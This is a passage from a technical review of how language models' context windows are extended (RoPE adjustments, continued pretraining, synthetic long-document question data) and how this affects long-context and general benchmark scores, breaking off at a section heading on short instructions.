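# Teaching language models to use long contexts with synthetic data, and what it does to their general performance

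## How a context window is extended, and how the result is measured

A large language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Meta's LLaMA, released in early 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens. Llama 2 had 4,096 and Llama 3 at first had 8,192, while a full-length novel can run past 100,000. To answer questions about a whole novel or a large code base, a model needs a much longer window and must be able to use it effectively.

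Developers rarely train models on long inputs from the start. Attention, the central operation in these models, compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the input length. Developers usually adapt a short-context model instead, one trained so far only on texts much shorter than the target length. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models both ways. Switching from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens late in training took about 40 per cent less computation than using 32,768 tokens throughout, with almost no loss in quality.

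Suitable training material for adaptation is scarce. Books and code repositories are long, but few come with questions and reliable answers, and writing those by hand means reading the whole document first. A language model can write such material in bulk. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether training on it teaches a model long-context behaviour, and about how it affects the abilities the model already had. Long-context behaviour here means finding, combining and reasoning over information spread through a long input, not merely accepting the input. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on open models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters.

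### Attention and position

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each a list of d numbers. To update a token, the model scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query with the earlier token's key. It divides the scores by the square root of d and converts them into weights that add up to one. The token's new representation is the weighted sum of the values, so tokens with higher scores contribute more to it.

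Those scores ignore word order unless something adds it. The common solution is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced. RoPE splits each query and key into d/2 pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point. For a token at position m, pair number i turns through the angle

angle = m × base^(−2i/d), with i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

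where the base is a fixed constant, in early models usually 10,000. Queries and keys both turn, so the score between two tokens depends only on how far apart they stand. Pair 0 turns by a full radian (57 degrees) per token. Later pairs turn more and more slowly, and the last one barely moves over thousands of tokens.

### Why a model fails past its trained length

A model predicts text very poorly when its input is longer than its context window. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving longer inputs to LLaMA 7B, which has a 2,048-token window. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose from about 7 to more than 1,000, the level of an untrained model. It failed to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was at position 2,900, so it was not simply ignoring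 the oldest tokens.

Their explanation is that the attention score, as a function of distance, is a sum of waves, one for each pair, and training constrains that sum only over the distances it covers. When Chen and colleagues fitted such a sum to random points, the curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within 2,048 tokens but could exceed 8,000 beyond that. A few scores of that size outweigh all the others. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) describes a similar collapse of attention in models that have no explicit position encoding and learn position indirectly.

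Training on longer texts alone hardly extends the context window. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA this way for more than 10,000 batches, and its effective window grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Xiong and colleagues found that Llama 2 could not attend beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens even after extensive training on long sequences. So developers first change the rotation that encodes token positions, then train the model.

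There are two main ways to change it. Position interpolation, the proposal of Chen and colleagues, divides every position by the factor of extension, so that token 32,768 gets the angles that token 4,096 used to have. The alternative is to raise the base. Take lists of 128 numbers, as in LLaMA 7B, a base of 10,000, and an extension from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens:

| | Fastest pair, neighbouring tokens | Slowest pair, tokens 4,096 apart | Slowest pair, tokens 32,768 apart |
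|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 57° | 27° | 217° |
| Positions divided by 8 | 7° | 3.4° | 27° |
| Base raised to 500,000 | 57° | 0.6° | 4.6° |

In the original model, the slowest pair never turned more than 27 degrees, so the model never encountered an angle of 217 degrees in training. Both remedies bring the angle back into the trained range. Interpolation also reduces the angle between neighbouring tokens in the fastest pair from 57 degrees to 7, whereas a higher base leaves that pair unchanged and slows the others progressively. The middle column shows that, under either remedy, two tokens inside the old window no longer have the angle between them that the model learned, which is one suspected cause of the later loss of general ability.

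Raising the base has become the usual choice. Xiong and colleagues compared the variants by having each model return the first sentence of its input, and only the model with the base raised to 500,000 kept its performance up to 32,768 tokens. There is less agreement on how far to raise the base. A common rule multiplies the old base by s^(d/(d−2)), where s is the factor by which the context window is extended. In the example above, this gives a base of about 83,000, just enough to keep the slowest pair at 27 degrees.

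In practice, the base is often set higher than the rule suggests. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), the study behind the ProLong models, extended Llama 3 to 64,000 tokens. The rule suggests a base of 4 million for that length, but 8 million gave better results, and keeping the original 500,000 did serious damage. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) offer a reason in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*. They derived how much more attention a similar token receives, on average, than a random one at the same distance, and found that this difference is proportional to the sum of the cosines of all the rotation angles. If the sum is negative, random tokens receive more attention on average than similar ones. Keeping it positive over the whole window requires a minimum base of about 640,000 for 32,000 tokens and 7.8 million for 128,000.

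Some working models use a base below this minimum. Xiong and colleagues' base of 500,000 is somewhat below it. *Instella* (2025) extended a 3-billion-parameter model from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens by raising the base in two steps to 3.7 million, less than half the supposed minimum. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) settled on 4 million for the same length and saw no need for aggressive increases. Men and colleagues concede that the bound is not strict, because stacked layers can pass information further than any single layer reaches. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) adds an upper limit, above which the slowest rotations become too small to register in the computer's arithmetic. The base seems to have a fairly wide tolerable range and to do damage when it is far too low.

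Getting a model to use distant text takes training as well as a change to the angles. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) tested YaRN, a popular method that combines interpolation with a base change, without any further training. On inputs up to twice the original length, the model behaved almost exactly as if the input had been cut to fit the old window. They attribute this to the slow pairs, which every such method must compress and which the model uses most for matching tokens by content.

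### The two stages of training

That training usually comes in two stages. The first, continued pretraining, resumes the model's original task of predicting the next token of plain text, now on long sequences. The loss, which training minimizes, is the average of −log P(token | all tokens before it) over the sequence. Xiong and colleagues trained on 400 billion tokens, *Instella* used about 40 billion, and *LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1 billion in its analysis of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Chen and colleagues needed only 1,000 steps after interpolation, and the choice of texts made little difference, which they took as a sign that the model was adjusting to new positions rather than acquiring knowledge.

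The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a request with a good answer, and for long contexts the request includes a long document. The loss normally covers only the answer. For instance, *Scaling Instruction-Tuned LLMs to Million-Token Contexts via Hierarchical Synthetic Data Generation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) masked the document and the question out of the loss so that the model would not be trained to reproduce them.

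Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, counted the long input in the training loss as well. Their model's score on QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages, rose from 59.3 to 77.3, and its scores on four other long-input tests also improved. They attribute the gains to steadier learning when a document of many thousands of tokens comes with an answer of a few dozen. But counting the input also means that their second stage included much of the same kind of training as the first, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain came from the questions and answers themselves.

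### What "without long human-written data" can mean

The common claim that a model can learn long contexts without long human-written data is easy to misread because it can mean at least four things.

The mildest use of synthetic data keeps long documents written by people and generates only the instructions. Xiong et al. picked a random chunk of a long document, had Llama 2 Chat write a question and answer about that chunk, and used the whole document as the input. He et al. did something similar with 7,772 books. Neither method needed human annotators.

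Other researchers join short human texts until they fill the window. Distant parts of the combined text may be unrelated unless someone adds questions that span several of the texts, but the method can still work surprisingly well. Xiong and colleagues removed most of the long documents from the Llama 2 pretraining mix and continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on what remained. The model kept most of its gains on long inputs. On QuALITY it improved by 67 per cent over plain Llama 2, compared with 60 per cent when the long documents were left in, but on meeting summaries the model trained with the long documents improved more.

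The long text can also be synthetic. A generator model may write a long document, or a program may produce thousands of invented records and a question about one of them. With a program, the right answer is certain, but the text hardly resembles anything people read.

Finally, some methods use no long text. *PoSE* (2023) trains on texts that fit the original window but skips some position numbers, so that the model learns from large distances between tokens. Dong and colleagues use a version of this technique alongside ordinary training on long texts. They keep the position numbers of the opening tokens, give the closing tokens numbers that end at the target length, and number the middle tokens somewhere in between. Gelberg and colleagues removed the position encoding after pretraining, then briefly recalibrated their models at the original length. The models, which had up to 7 billion parameters,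 then retrieved information from sequences longer than any in their training.

Much of the disagreement over whether synthetic data is enough arises because people have different items on this list in mind. For example, a result about real books with machine-written questions is no evidence that a model can do without real books.

### Tests for long inputs

In the simplest test, needle retrieval, the tester hides one sentence or number in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model for it. RULER extends this with synthetic tasks of any chosen length, including questions that need several linked facts. InfiniteBench tests retrieval, summarising and question answering on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. LongBench tests summarising, question answering and fact-checking on inputs of around 10,000 tokens. HELMET groups its tasks by use, including recall, answering from retrieved documents, re-ranking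 search results by relevance, learning from many examples in the prompt, and summarising.

Many earlier papers relied on perplexity instead. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | all tokens before it) )

so a model that gives every actual next token a high probability has a low perplexity. It needs no questions and no human answers, and it does catch outright collapse, like LLaMA's jump past 1,000. Low perplexity on a long text, however, says very little about whether the model used the distant parts.

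Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, investigated why perplexity is a poor measure of long-context ability. For each token in a set of government reports, they compared the model's prediction given the full preceding text with its prediction given only the short passage just before the token. Fewer than 10 per cent of tokens depended strongly on the distant text. The rest could be predicted from the nearby words, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects how well the model uses short context. Perplexity over all tokens showed almost no correlation with LongBench scores, but perplexity over only the context-dependent tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with them.

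A model can have low perplexity and still be very poor at using long contexts. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), Llama 2 matched long-window models on perplexity despite its 4,096-token window. Men and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a small RoPE base of 500 and trained it on 32,000-token sequences. Its perplexity stayed low even at 128,000 tokens, but it could not retrieve a fact from a 1,000-token text.

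Fang and colleagues think better averaging solves the problem. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They proved that if a standard transformer copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and confidently, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with almost equally low perplexity. A long row of zeros with a single one at the end is an example. They acknowledge that much of the proof also depends on averaging, but argue separately that perplexity rewards confidence as well as correctness, so a less accurate model can score better even on single predictions.

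Needle tests at least require the model to retrieve information from earlier in the text, but they are too easy. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, every variant with a modified position encoding scored perfectly on a hidden-passkey task, including those that failed to return the first sentence of a full-length input.

Results that He and colleagues report for two existing 8-billion-parameter models show the same pattern. On InfiniteBench, a Llama 3 model that the company Gradient AI had extended to a million tokens found every passkey, and so did Llama 3.1, whose window is 128,000 tokens. Despite its longer advertised window, the Gradient model did worse than Llama 3.1 at looking up one value among many similar key-value pairs (15.6 against 42.7) and at answering questions about long English texts (14.3 against 24.8).

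### Tests for everything else

General performance means scores on ordinary short-input tests. Two that recur throughout this literature are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across the sciences, humanities and social sciences, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Comparing scores before and after extension shows whether extending the window made the model worse at these tests. Neither test is a good measure of coding or of following detailed instructions, so those abilities could get worse while the MMLU score stays steady.

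A drop on such tests is often called catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability through training on something else. Losing an ability that the long texts do not exercise does not raise the training loss, so training can change the weights that supported it. The standard countermeasure is replay, which mixes short, general data of the kind the model learned from earlier into the long-context training. Forgetting is only one possible cause of a drop, because the altered rotation angles change the model's internal activations on short texts before any further training.

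## The case that machine-written questions about long documents are enough

Developers need good questions with correct answers to teach a model to answer questions about whole books. Writing those seems to require a model that already understands whole books, which looks circular. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) faced this problem in *CLIPPER* when they wanted data to train models to judge whether claims about a novel are true. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 67.4 per cent on a human-written test of this kind. They asked how anyone could produce and check synthetic data for a task that no model does reliably.

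A model with a short context can write training data for a model with a long one, at least for questions whose answer is in a passage or survives in a summary. Usually, a program cuts a book into passages short enough for an ordinary model, and a generator model summarises them and writes questions and answers from a single passage, a few passages or the summaries. The new model then trains on those questions and answers with the whole book as its input, as in the work of Xiong and colleagues. It must find the right passage among perhaps 100,000 tokens, which the generator never had to do.

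A 2024 blog post by Alibaba's Qwen team, *Generalizing an LLM from 8k to 1M Context using Qwen-Agent*, describes a plan to turn a weak chat model with an 8,000-token window into an agent that can handle a million tokens, have the agent write training data, and train a long-context model on that data. The agent checks a long text in 512-token chunks, keeps what is relevant, and breaks complicated questions into simpler ones. On two tests designed for 256,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model used as an agent, reading 4,000 tokens at a time, beat the same model reading everything at once. The post gives results only for the agent, not for a model trained on its output.

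A model trained this way can outperform the workflow that wrote its training data. In *ACER*, Gao, Zhang and Callan (2024) had the short-context Llama 3 8B rate chunks of a long input for relevance and write a reasoned answer from the best ones. They then trained a long-window version of the same model to produce that answer from the full input, without showing it which chunks the workflow had picked. The trained model beat the workflow on all three tests, including Natural Questions, where it answered 44.6 per cent correctly, against 40.8 for the workflow. But the training questions came from existing datasets, and the long-window version had already trained on long human-written documents, so only the answers were synthetic.

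*CLIPPER* gives the clearest comparison between splitting a book and using it whole. When Pham and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet entire novels and asked for true and false claims about them, 26.9 per cent of the claims checked were free of errors. When they gave it chapter outlines and a short book summary instead, 83.3 per cent were. This method still used long context, because GPT-4o wrote the summary from the full text. Most of the improvement came from fewer duplicates, fewer giveaway references to chapters and fewer explanations that cited the wrong chapter. The share of invalid claims fell only slightly, from 11.5 to 9.1 per cent.

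Training on 16,000 of these claims raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 27.9 to 76.0 per cent on held-out synthetic claims, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 per cent on claims written by human readers. Pham and colleagues suggest that the human claims often depend on details the outlines leave out. If so, the summarising step limits what a model can learn from the data.

Other researchers have found weak points in the same steps. *Savaal* (2025), which describes a system for writing quiz questions, warns that questions written section by section miss ideas that span several sections, and that summaries drop or distort details. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) reports that merging chunk summaries does not produce a faithful summary even with the best models, and that adding source passages back in helps.

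A question written from a few pages can also have a different answer in the full document. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* therefore requires the question to name the section or pages it refers to, which makes the answer unambiguous but also tells the model where to look. Pham and colleagues counted such references as errors for that reason.

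### From one book to a million tokens

He et al. applied the split-and-summarise method to inputs of up to a million tokens. They split each book into 12,000-token sections and each section into 4,000-token chunks. Their main generator, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, summarised the pieces and the whole book, then wrote two sets of questions.

The first set, called hierarchical, opens with a question based on the summary of the whole book. The next question comes from a randomly chosen section, and the one after that from a chunk inside it. Each later question is equally likely to go deeper into the same chunk, move to the next chunk or move to the next section.

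The second set, the diverse questions, has no order. For each question, the program picks a chunk and a question type, such as a character's motives, a cause and its effect, or a specific detail. For multi-hop questions, which require combining separate pieces of information, the program gives the generator two to four chunks at once.

A single book rarely fills a million tokens, so He and colleagues join several. After each book they place five hierarchical and five diverse questions about it, followed by nine diverse questions about earlier books. Each earlier book also has a 60 per cent chance of getting three more hierarchical questions. The million-token examples contain twelve books, so the last book is followed by an average of about 20 of these extra hierarchical questions (11 × 0.6 × 3). Questions about earlier books require the model to use text from furthest back, past whole books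 irrelevant to the answer.

The dataset has 25 hierarchical and 50 diverse questions for each of the 7,772 books, or 582,900 question-answer pairs in total, and took about two days to generate. The training examples total roughly 1.4 billion tokens: 2,000 examples of 180,000 tokens, 1,280 of 350,000, 600 of 650,000 and 200 of a million. He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on them in that order, adjusting the rotary position embedding as the length grew.

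The paper's sample conversation shows how rough such data can be. One book's summary opens by acknowledging the volunteer who digitised the book. The same essay question about the theme of justice appears for two different books, and it repeats an example from the generator's instructions word for word. The question names neither book, so only its place in the conversation shows which one it is about.

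### What improved

The table gives the scores after each stage. The column for the other seven tasks is the InfiniteBench average recalculated without key-value retrieval.

| Llama 3.1 8B | InfiniteBench, all eight tasks | Key-value retrieval | Other seven tasks | LongBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.31 | 42.66 | 52.54 | 48.11 | 68.21 |
| After 180,000 tokens | 59.45 | 88.66 | 55.28 | 47.58 | – |
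| After 350,000 tokens | 59.26 | 92.00 | 54.58 | 47.34 | 66.29 |
| After 650,000 tokens | 56.51 | 63.33 | 55.53 | 46.18 | 65.80 |
| After 1 million tokens | 54.80 | 57.33 | 54.43 | 46.42 | 65.08 |

The average across the eight tasks rose by 8.14 points at the first stage. About 70 per cent of that gain came from key-value retrieval, which rose by 46 points and so added 5.75 points to the average. The other seven tasks improved by 2.7 points on average. Key-value retrieval also accounts for most of the later decline, since the other tasks stayed roughly level through all four stages.

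He and colleagues attribute the jump to the questions that return to earlier books, which train the model to connect a question with the right stretch of text. That explanation is plausible, but looking up values in a list is a narrow part of long-context behaviour. The rise in the score for answering questions about long English texts, from 24.83 to 34.26, is better evidence of the method's practical value. But the summarising score fell from 27.63 to 24.01 at the first stage and to 23.06 by the last, even though the training data includes a summary of every book.

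The smaller differences are hard to interpret because He and colleagues used only 150 samples per task, which gives a score of around 70 per cent a standard error of nearly 4 points. The multiple-choice gain, from 68 to 74, could partly be luck, but the gain in key-value retrieval is too large for luck to explain.

RULER is the better test of whether the longer window works, because He and colleagues ran it up to the full million tokens. The final model scored 62.95 per cent at a million tokens and 76.88 per cent at about 524,000. Llama 3.1 with its position encoding rescaled and no further training scored 48.81 and 62.53 per cent. Training on the synthetic data added about 14 points at both lengths, but the model already scored well above zero without it.

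These results don't show that machine-written questions are enough to turn a short-context model into a long-context one, because Llama 3.1 already had a 128,000-token window. Meta had extended its context through continued pretraining on 800 billion tokens (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *WildLong*), more than 500 times the amount He and colleagues used, and had then fine-tuned it on long data. The books He and colleagues used were also written by humans.

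Gradient AI's million-token model, which scored 41.04 on InfiniteBench, is also an imperfect comparison. It started from the older Llama 3, which had a much shorter context window, so the gap in scores may come from the starting model as much as from the data.

Undertraining may explain the falling scores at the later stages. He et al. believe their 650,000- and million-token models are undertrained because training at those lengths across several machines was so slow. The last stage had just 200 examples. Longer training might improve the scores, but they did not try it.

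### Does the order of the questions matter?

He et al. consider ordering questions from general to particular central to their method. They tested it on single books of 100,000 tokens, training on 300 to 600 examples for each variant. On InfiniteBench, the model trained on ordered questions scored 52.08, and the one trained on the same kind of questions without the order scored 50.69. The starting model scored 51.31, so the unordered version did worse, although they write that both versions outperformed it. A model trained on diverse questions with no hierarchy scored 52.41, slightly above the ordered version.

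The best variant, at 54.70, added multi-hop questions to the ordered ones. He et al. take this as evidence that such questions teach broader reasoning, but the individual task scores don't support that. Unlike the other variants, the multi-hop variant lost no accuracy on the two easiest tasks, finding a hidden passkey and a hidden number. Without those two tasks, it averages 40.2, and the variant with only ordered questions averages 40.6.

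With two joined books and 180,000 tokens, every mixture beat the starting model by at least 5 points, and the mixtures scored within 3 points of each other. The lowest score, 56.63, came from the mixture whose label doesn't list questions that return to the first book. That mixture was also the weakest at key-value retrieval, which fits the paper's explanation of that gain.

The best mixture has the same eight scores as the first-stage model in the main results, so the two are presumably the same model. If so, the largest improvement in the study took at most 600 examples, or about 110 million tokens. So little training is more likely to have drawn out an ability that Llama 3.1 already had than to have built a new one. Generating the data with a smaller model, even Llama 3.1 8B itself, gave similar average scores.

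### Starting from the question

A question written from a chunk can only be about that chunk. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by writing the question before choosing the documents. GPT-4o invents a task that needs several pieces of information and writes search queries for it. A retriever, which ranks texts by relevance, then searches 10 million web pages for suitable documents.

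The generator summarises these documents in chunks of at most 4,000 tokens, keeping only what is relevant to the question, and summarises the summaries again if they are still too long. It then writes the answer from the resulting summaries. Each training example contains the question, the full documents and the answer, but not the summaries. Wang and colleagues made 69,000 such examples, with an average length of 66,800 tokens. They also made 10,000 examples with long answers, by taking existing documents and having the generator write an instruction that might have produced each one.

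The researchers extended Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from 128,000 tokens to a million in three stages, quadrupling the RoPE base each time. The 8-billion-parameter model never processed more than 256,000 tokens at once in training. For the longer stages, they skipped position numbers, as in *PoSE*. On RULER, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.0 at 128,000 tokens, against 78.5 for the original Llama 3.1, and 69.6 at a million, against 64.3 for Gradient's model. It was slightly worse than the original at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Model size made a large difference at a million tokens, where the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 38.8.

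Wang and colleagues' full mixture combined synthetic examples with ordinary short instructions and long human-written books, scientific papers and code. They also trained on parts of this mixture, which gives a better idea of what the synthetic examples contribute.

| 8-billion-parameter model, RULER score | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE base raised, no training | 58.8 | 48.1 |
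| Short instructions only | 61.0 | 46.6 |
| Everything except the synthetic data | 78.2 | 63.5 |
| Everything, synthetic data by Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 66.1 |
| Everything, synthetic data by GPT-4o | 82.0 | 69.6 |

At a million tokens, the full mixture scored 21.5 points higher than the change of base alone. When Wang and colleagues left out the synthetic data, that gain shrank by only 6.1 points. At 128,000 tokens, the gain was 23.2 points, and leaving out the synthetic data reduced it by only 3.8. The synthetic questions helped, but most of the gain came from the other data, and not every group that has added such questions has seen a gain from them.

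The "own" in the paper's title also needs qualification, because the headline results depend on GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one being trained. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the data itself, which is bootstrapping in the strict sense, the gain over using no synthetic data shrank to only 1.8 points at 128,000 tokens and 2.6 at a million. At 32,000 tokens, the model did slightly worse than without the data, scoring 83.7 against 84.9.

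Wang and colleagues also used their workflow to answer questions directly, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. On 128,000-token inputs, the workflow scored higher than the same model given the whole input at once on two question-answering tasks (89 against 80, and 59 against 47). It scored lower on variable tracking (25.4 against 58.2), which requires following a chain of assignments through the text, because summarising each chunk separately loses the chain.

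The trained model scored 91.2 on variable tracking at the same length, far above both. As in *ACER*, the training seems to have taught the model more than the workflow could do itself, although the long human-written texts in the mixture may also have contributed. The model showed no such improvement at finding the most common words in a long list, where it scored 99.1 at 4,000 tokens and 1.9 at 128,000.

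Results on short-context tests were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and gained more than 3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The clear loss was on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 77.4 to 65.9, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 73.9 to 57.0, even though the training mixture contained more than half a million short instruction examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that those examples were not good enough and suggest a newer collection.

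### Questions modelled on real requests

People ask for many things besides facts and summaries, such as continuing a story, criticising an argument or comparing two reports. Li and colleagues tried to reproduce this variety. They took 32,000 long requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot, and had GPT-4 label each with features such as the user's purpose, the task and the desired output format. They then linked features that occur in the same conversation and generated new combinations by following these links at random. GPT-4 turned each combination of six features into an instruction, fitted it to a real document of a suitable type and wrote the response.

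The weight of a link is the logarithm of the number of conversations in which its two features occur together, plus a small constant. Li and colleagues say the logarithm keeps very common pairs from dominating. But the probability of each step is

p(next feature) = exp(weight) / Σ exp(weights of all possible next features)

and the exponential cancels the logarithm. The walk simply follows the raw counts, and common pairs are as dominant as they were in the conversations.

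*WildLong* avoids the circularity objection in a different way from the other methods. GPT-4 reads everything in full before it answers, but the inputs are fairly short, either one document of up to 30,000 tokens or two of up to 20,000 each. The method therefore relies on GPT-4 already handling inputs of this length, and on the trained model applying what it learns to longer ones. The final dataset has 150,000 instruction-response pairs.

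Training on this data raised Mistral 7B's score from 65.9 to 80.6 on RULER, averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and from 30.6 to 41.2 on HELMET. Much of the RULER gain came from a change to the position encoding. Li and colleagues had also raised Mistral's RoPE base tenfold, which they report improved its RULER scores by 18.6 points at 64,000 tokens and 32.7 at 128,000. If the average covers the usual six lengths, those two improvements account for about 8.5 of the 14.7 points gained.

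Llama 3.1 8B is the cleaner test because its base model was left unchanged. Its score rose from 80.5 to 84.1 on RULER and from 44.5 to 46.5 on HELMET. It improved most on tasks that require aggregating details from across the input, where its score rose from 66.2 to 74.3. Three earlier sets of long instructions raised the same model's RULER score to between 81.2 and 81.9 and hardly changed its aggregation score.

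The benefit of the random walks is less certain. Li and colleagues compared training on them with training on the original WildChat conversations, using 20,000 examples of each. Llama scored 82.6 with the random walks and 82.2 with the original conversations. The difference was larger for Mistral, which scored 78.0 and 73.0.

Li and colleagues mixed in no short examples, yet general performance held up. Across five short tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, Llama averaged 75.8 before training and 75.9 after. Mistral fell from 58.2 to 55.0 when they raised its base, and training brought it back up to 57.4. They credit the variety of their data, but a low learning rate may also have helped. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and theirs for Llama was less than a hundredth of the one He and colleagues used. Without a run at a higher rate, we can't tell how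 much the data itself protected general performance.

### Relying too much on the document

By 2026 developers were using synthetic long data to train models much larger than 8 billion parameters. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes 10,000 long question-answer examples made from 3,500 public documents without human annotation. Training a 35-billion-parameter model on them improved its long-context understanding, and the gains carried over to instruction following and reasoning. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) argues for such methods in general. Because models still do worse as inputs grow, it reasons, they can improve just by extending to long inputs what they can already do on short ones.

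Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model with a 256,000-token context window. Yandex relied heavily on synthetic long-context data, including questions that draw on an entire book and questions about large spreadsheets. The model's scores on standard long-context tests rose. But the answers in such data are always in the supplied text, and the model came to depend on that text too much.

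Yandex asked the model factual questions with and without related documents that did not contain the answer. Adding these documents cut its score by 30 to 40 per cent. Tests like MMLU would not show this drop because they supply no documents. When Yandex added training questions paired with irrelevant documents, the drop shrank to 10 per cent.

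## The case that short instructions are enough once the model has read long texts

All the methods so far tune the model on long inputs with questions about them. Tianyu Gao, Alexander Wettig, Howard Yen and Danqi Chen at Princeton University left such examples out and got a better model. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, they argue that a model learns long-context behaviour during continued pretraining on long texts, so instruction tuning only has to teach it to answer requests, and ordinary short conversations can do that.

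Part of the ProLong researchers' evidence is that the benefits of long pretraining can fail to show up in tests until the model can follow instructions. They continued training Llama 3 8B on 5 billion tokens and tested it at several points, each time before and after tuning it on UltraChat, a public set of short chatbot conversations. Before tuning, its scores for answering from retrieved documents and re-ranking search results showed little or no clear improvement as it read more text. After tuning, they improved steadily. The tuning data was the same each time, so the improvement must have come from the additional pretraining.

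Pretraining on sequences longer than the test inputs also helped. The researchers took a model trained on 20 billion tokens in sequences of up to 64,000 tokens and trained it on 4 billion more, either at the same length or at 512,000. On 64,000-token tests, the version trained on longer sequences scored 32.9 on re-ranking, compared with 28.0 for the other version, and 98.5 on key-value recall, compared with 95.0. It also scored about half a point higher on two other tasks.

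The researchers explain this by counting stretches of text. Suppose a model can learn to connect facts 64,000 tokens apart only from stretches of exactly that length. Eight separate documents of 64,000 tokens contain eight such stretches, whereas one document of 512,000 tokens contains about 448,000 overlapping ones. In general, one document of n × d tokens contains (n − 1) × (d − 1) more stretches of d tokens than n documents of d tokens each. They concede that models generalise between distances, so the count is only a rough guide.

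### Adding synthetic data to short conversations

For the main experiment, the ProLong researchers continued pretraining the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on 40 billion tokens, half in sequences of up to 64,000 tokens and half in sequences of up to 512,000. They then tuned it on 1 billion tokens of UltraChat, whose conversations average 1,200 tokens and never exceed about 4,100. In further runs, synthetic long instruction data made up 1, 3, 10 or 50 per cent of the tuning tokens.

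The synthetic data came in three forms. For 40 per cent of it, Llama 3 8B wrote a question and answer about one random chunk of a long document, and the whole document served as the input. Another 30 per cent reused these pairs but replaced the document with a random list of its chunks, to imitate the output of a search system. The remaining 30 per cent were book summaries, which the same model wrote by summarising chunks and then summarising the summaries.

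The researchers tested each model on six kinds of HELMET task. They ran key-value recall, questions about books and summaries of legal cases at 512,000 tokens, and averaged the scores for the other three across 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The column for the other five tasks is recalculated from their scores.

| Synthetic share of tokens | All six tasks | Key-value recall | Other five tasks | All six tasks, data by Llama 3 70B |
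|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 | 65.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| 3% | 53.5 | 62.0 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| 10% | 53.9 | 70.3 | 50.7 | 53.6 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 45.8 | 42.7 | 49.7 |

The model trained with no synthetic data had the highest average. Key-value recall rose from 65.7 to 70.3 when synthetic data made up 10 per cent of the tokens, but the average of the other five tasks fell with every increase in the synthetic share.

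The synthetic data did not help even with the tasks it most resembled. It consisted largely of book summaries and questions about long documents. A share of just 1 per cent lowered the score for questions about books from 49.7 to 45.3, and a share of 50 per cent lowered the summarising score from 42.1 to 33.3.

A weak generator could have explained this, so the researchers repeated the experiment with data from Llama 3 70B. This weakened the evidence of harm. With 3 per cent synthetic data from the stronger model, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the model trained without any, a difference that could easily be chance. At 50 per cent, the loss was about half as large as with the weaker generator's data, and the score for questions about books rose slightly above the baseline, to 50.7. The quality of the pairs therefore matters, but better pairs still produced no overall gain.

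The drop at 50 per cent may also have occurred because the model had far fewer answer tokens to learn from. Every run used the same total number of tokens, so making half the data synthetic halved the number of conversations. The training loss counts only the answers, and a synthetic example is almost all document text. The shortage of answer tokens can't explain the smaller drops at 1 and 3 per cent, where nearly all the conversations remained.

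### Which short instructions?

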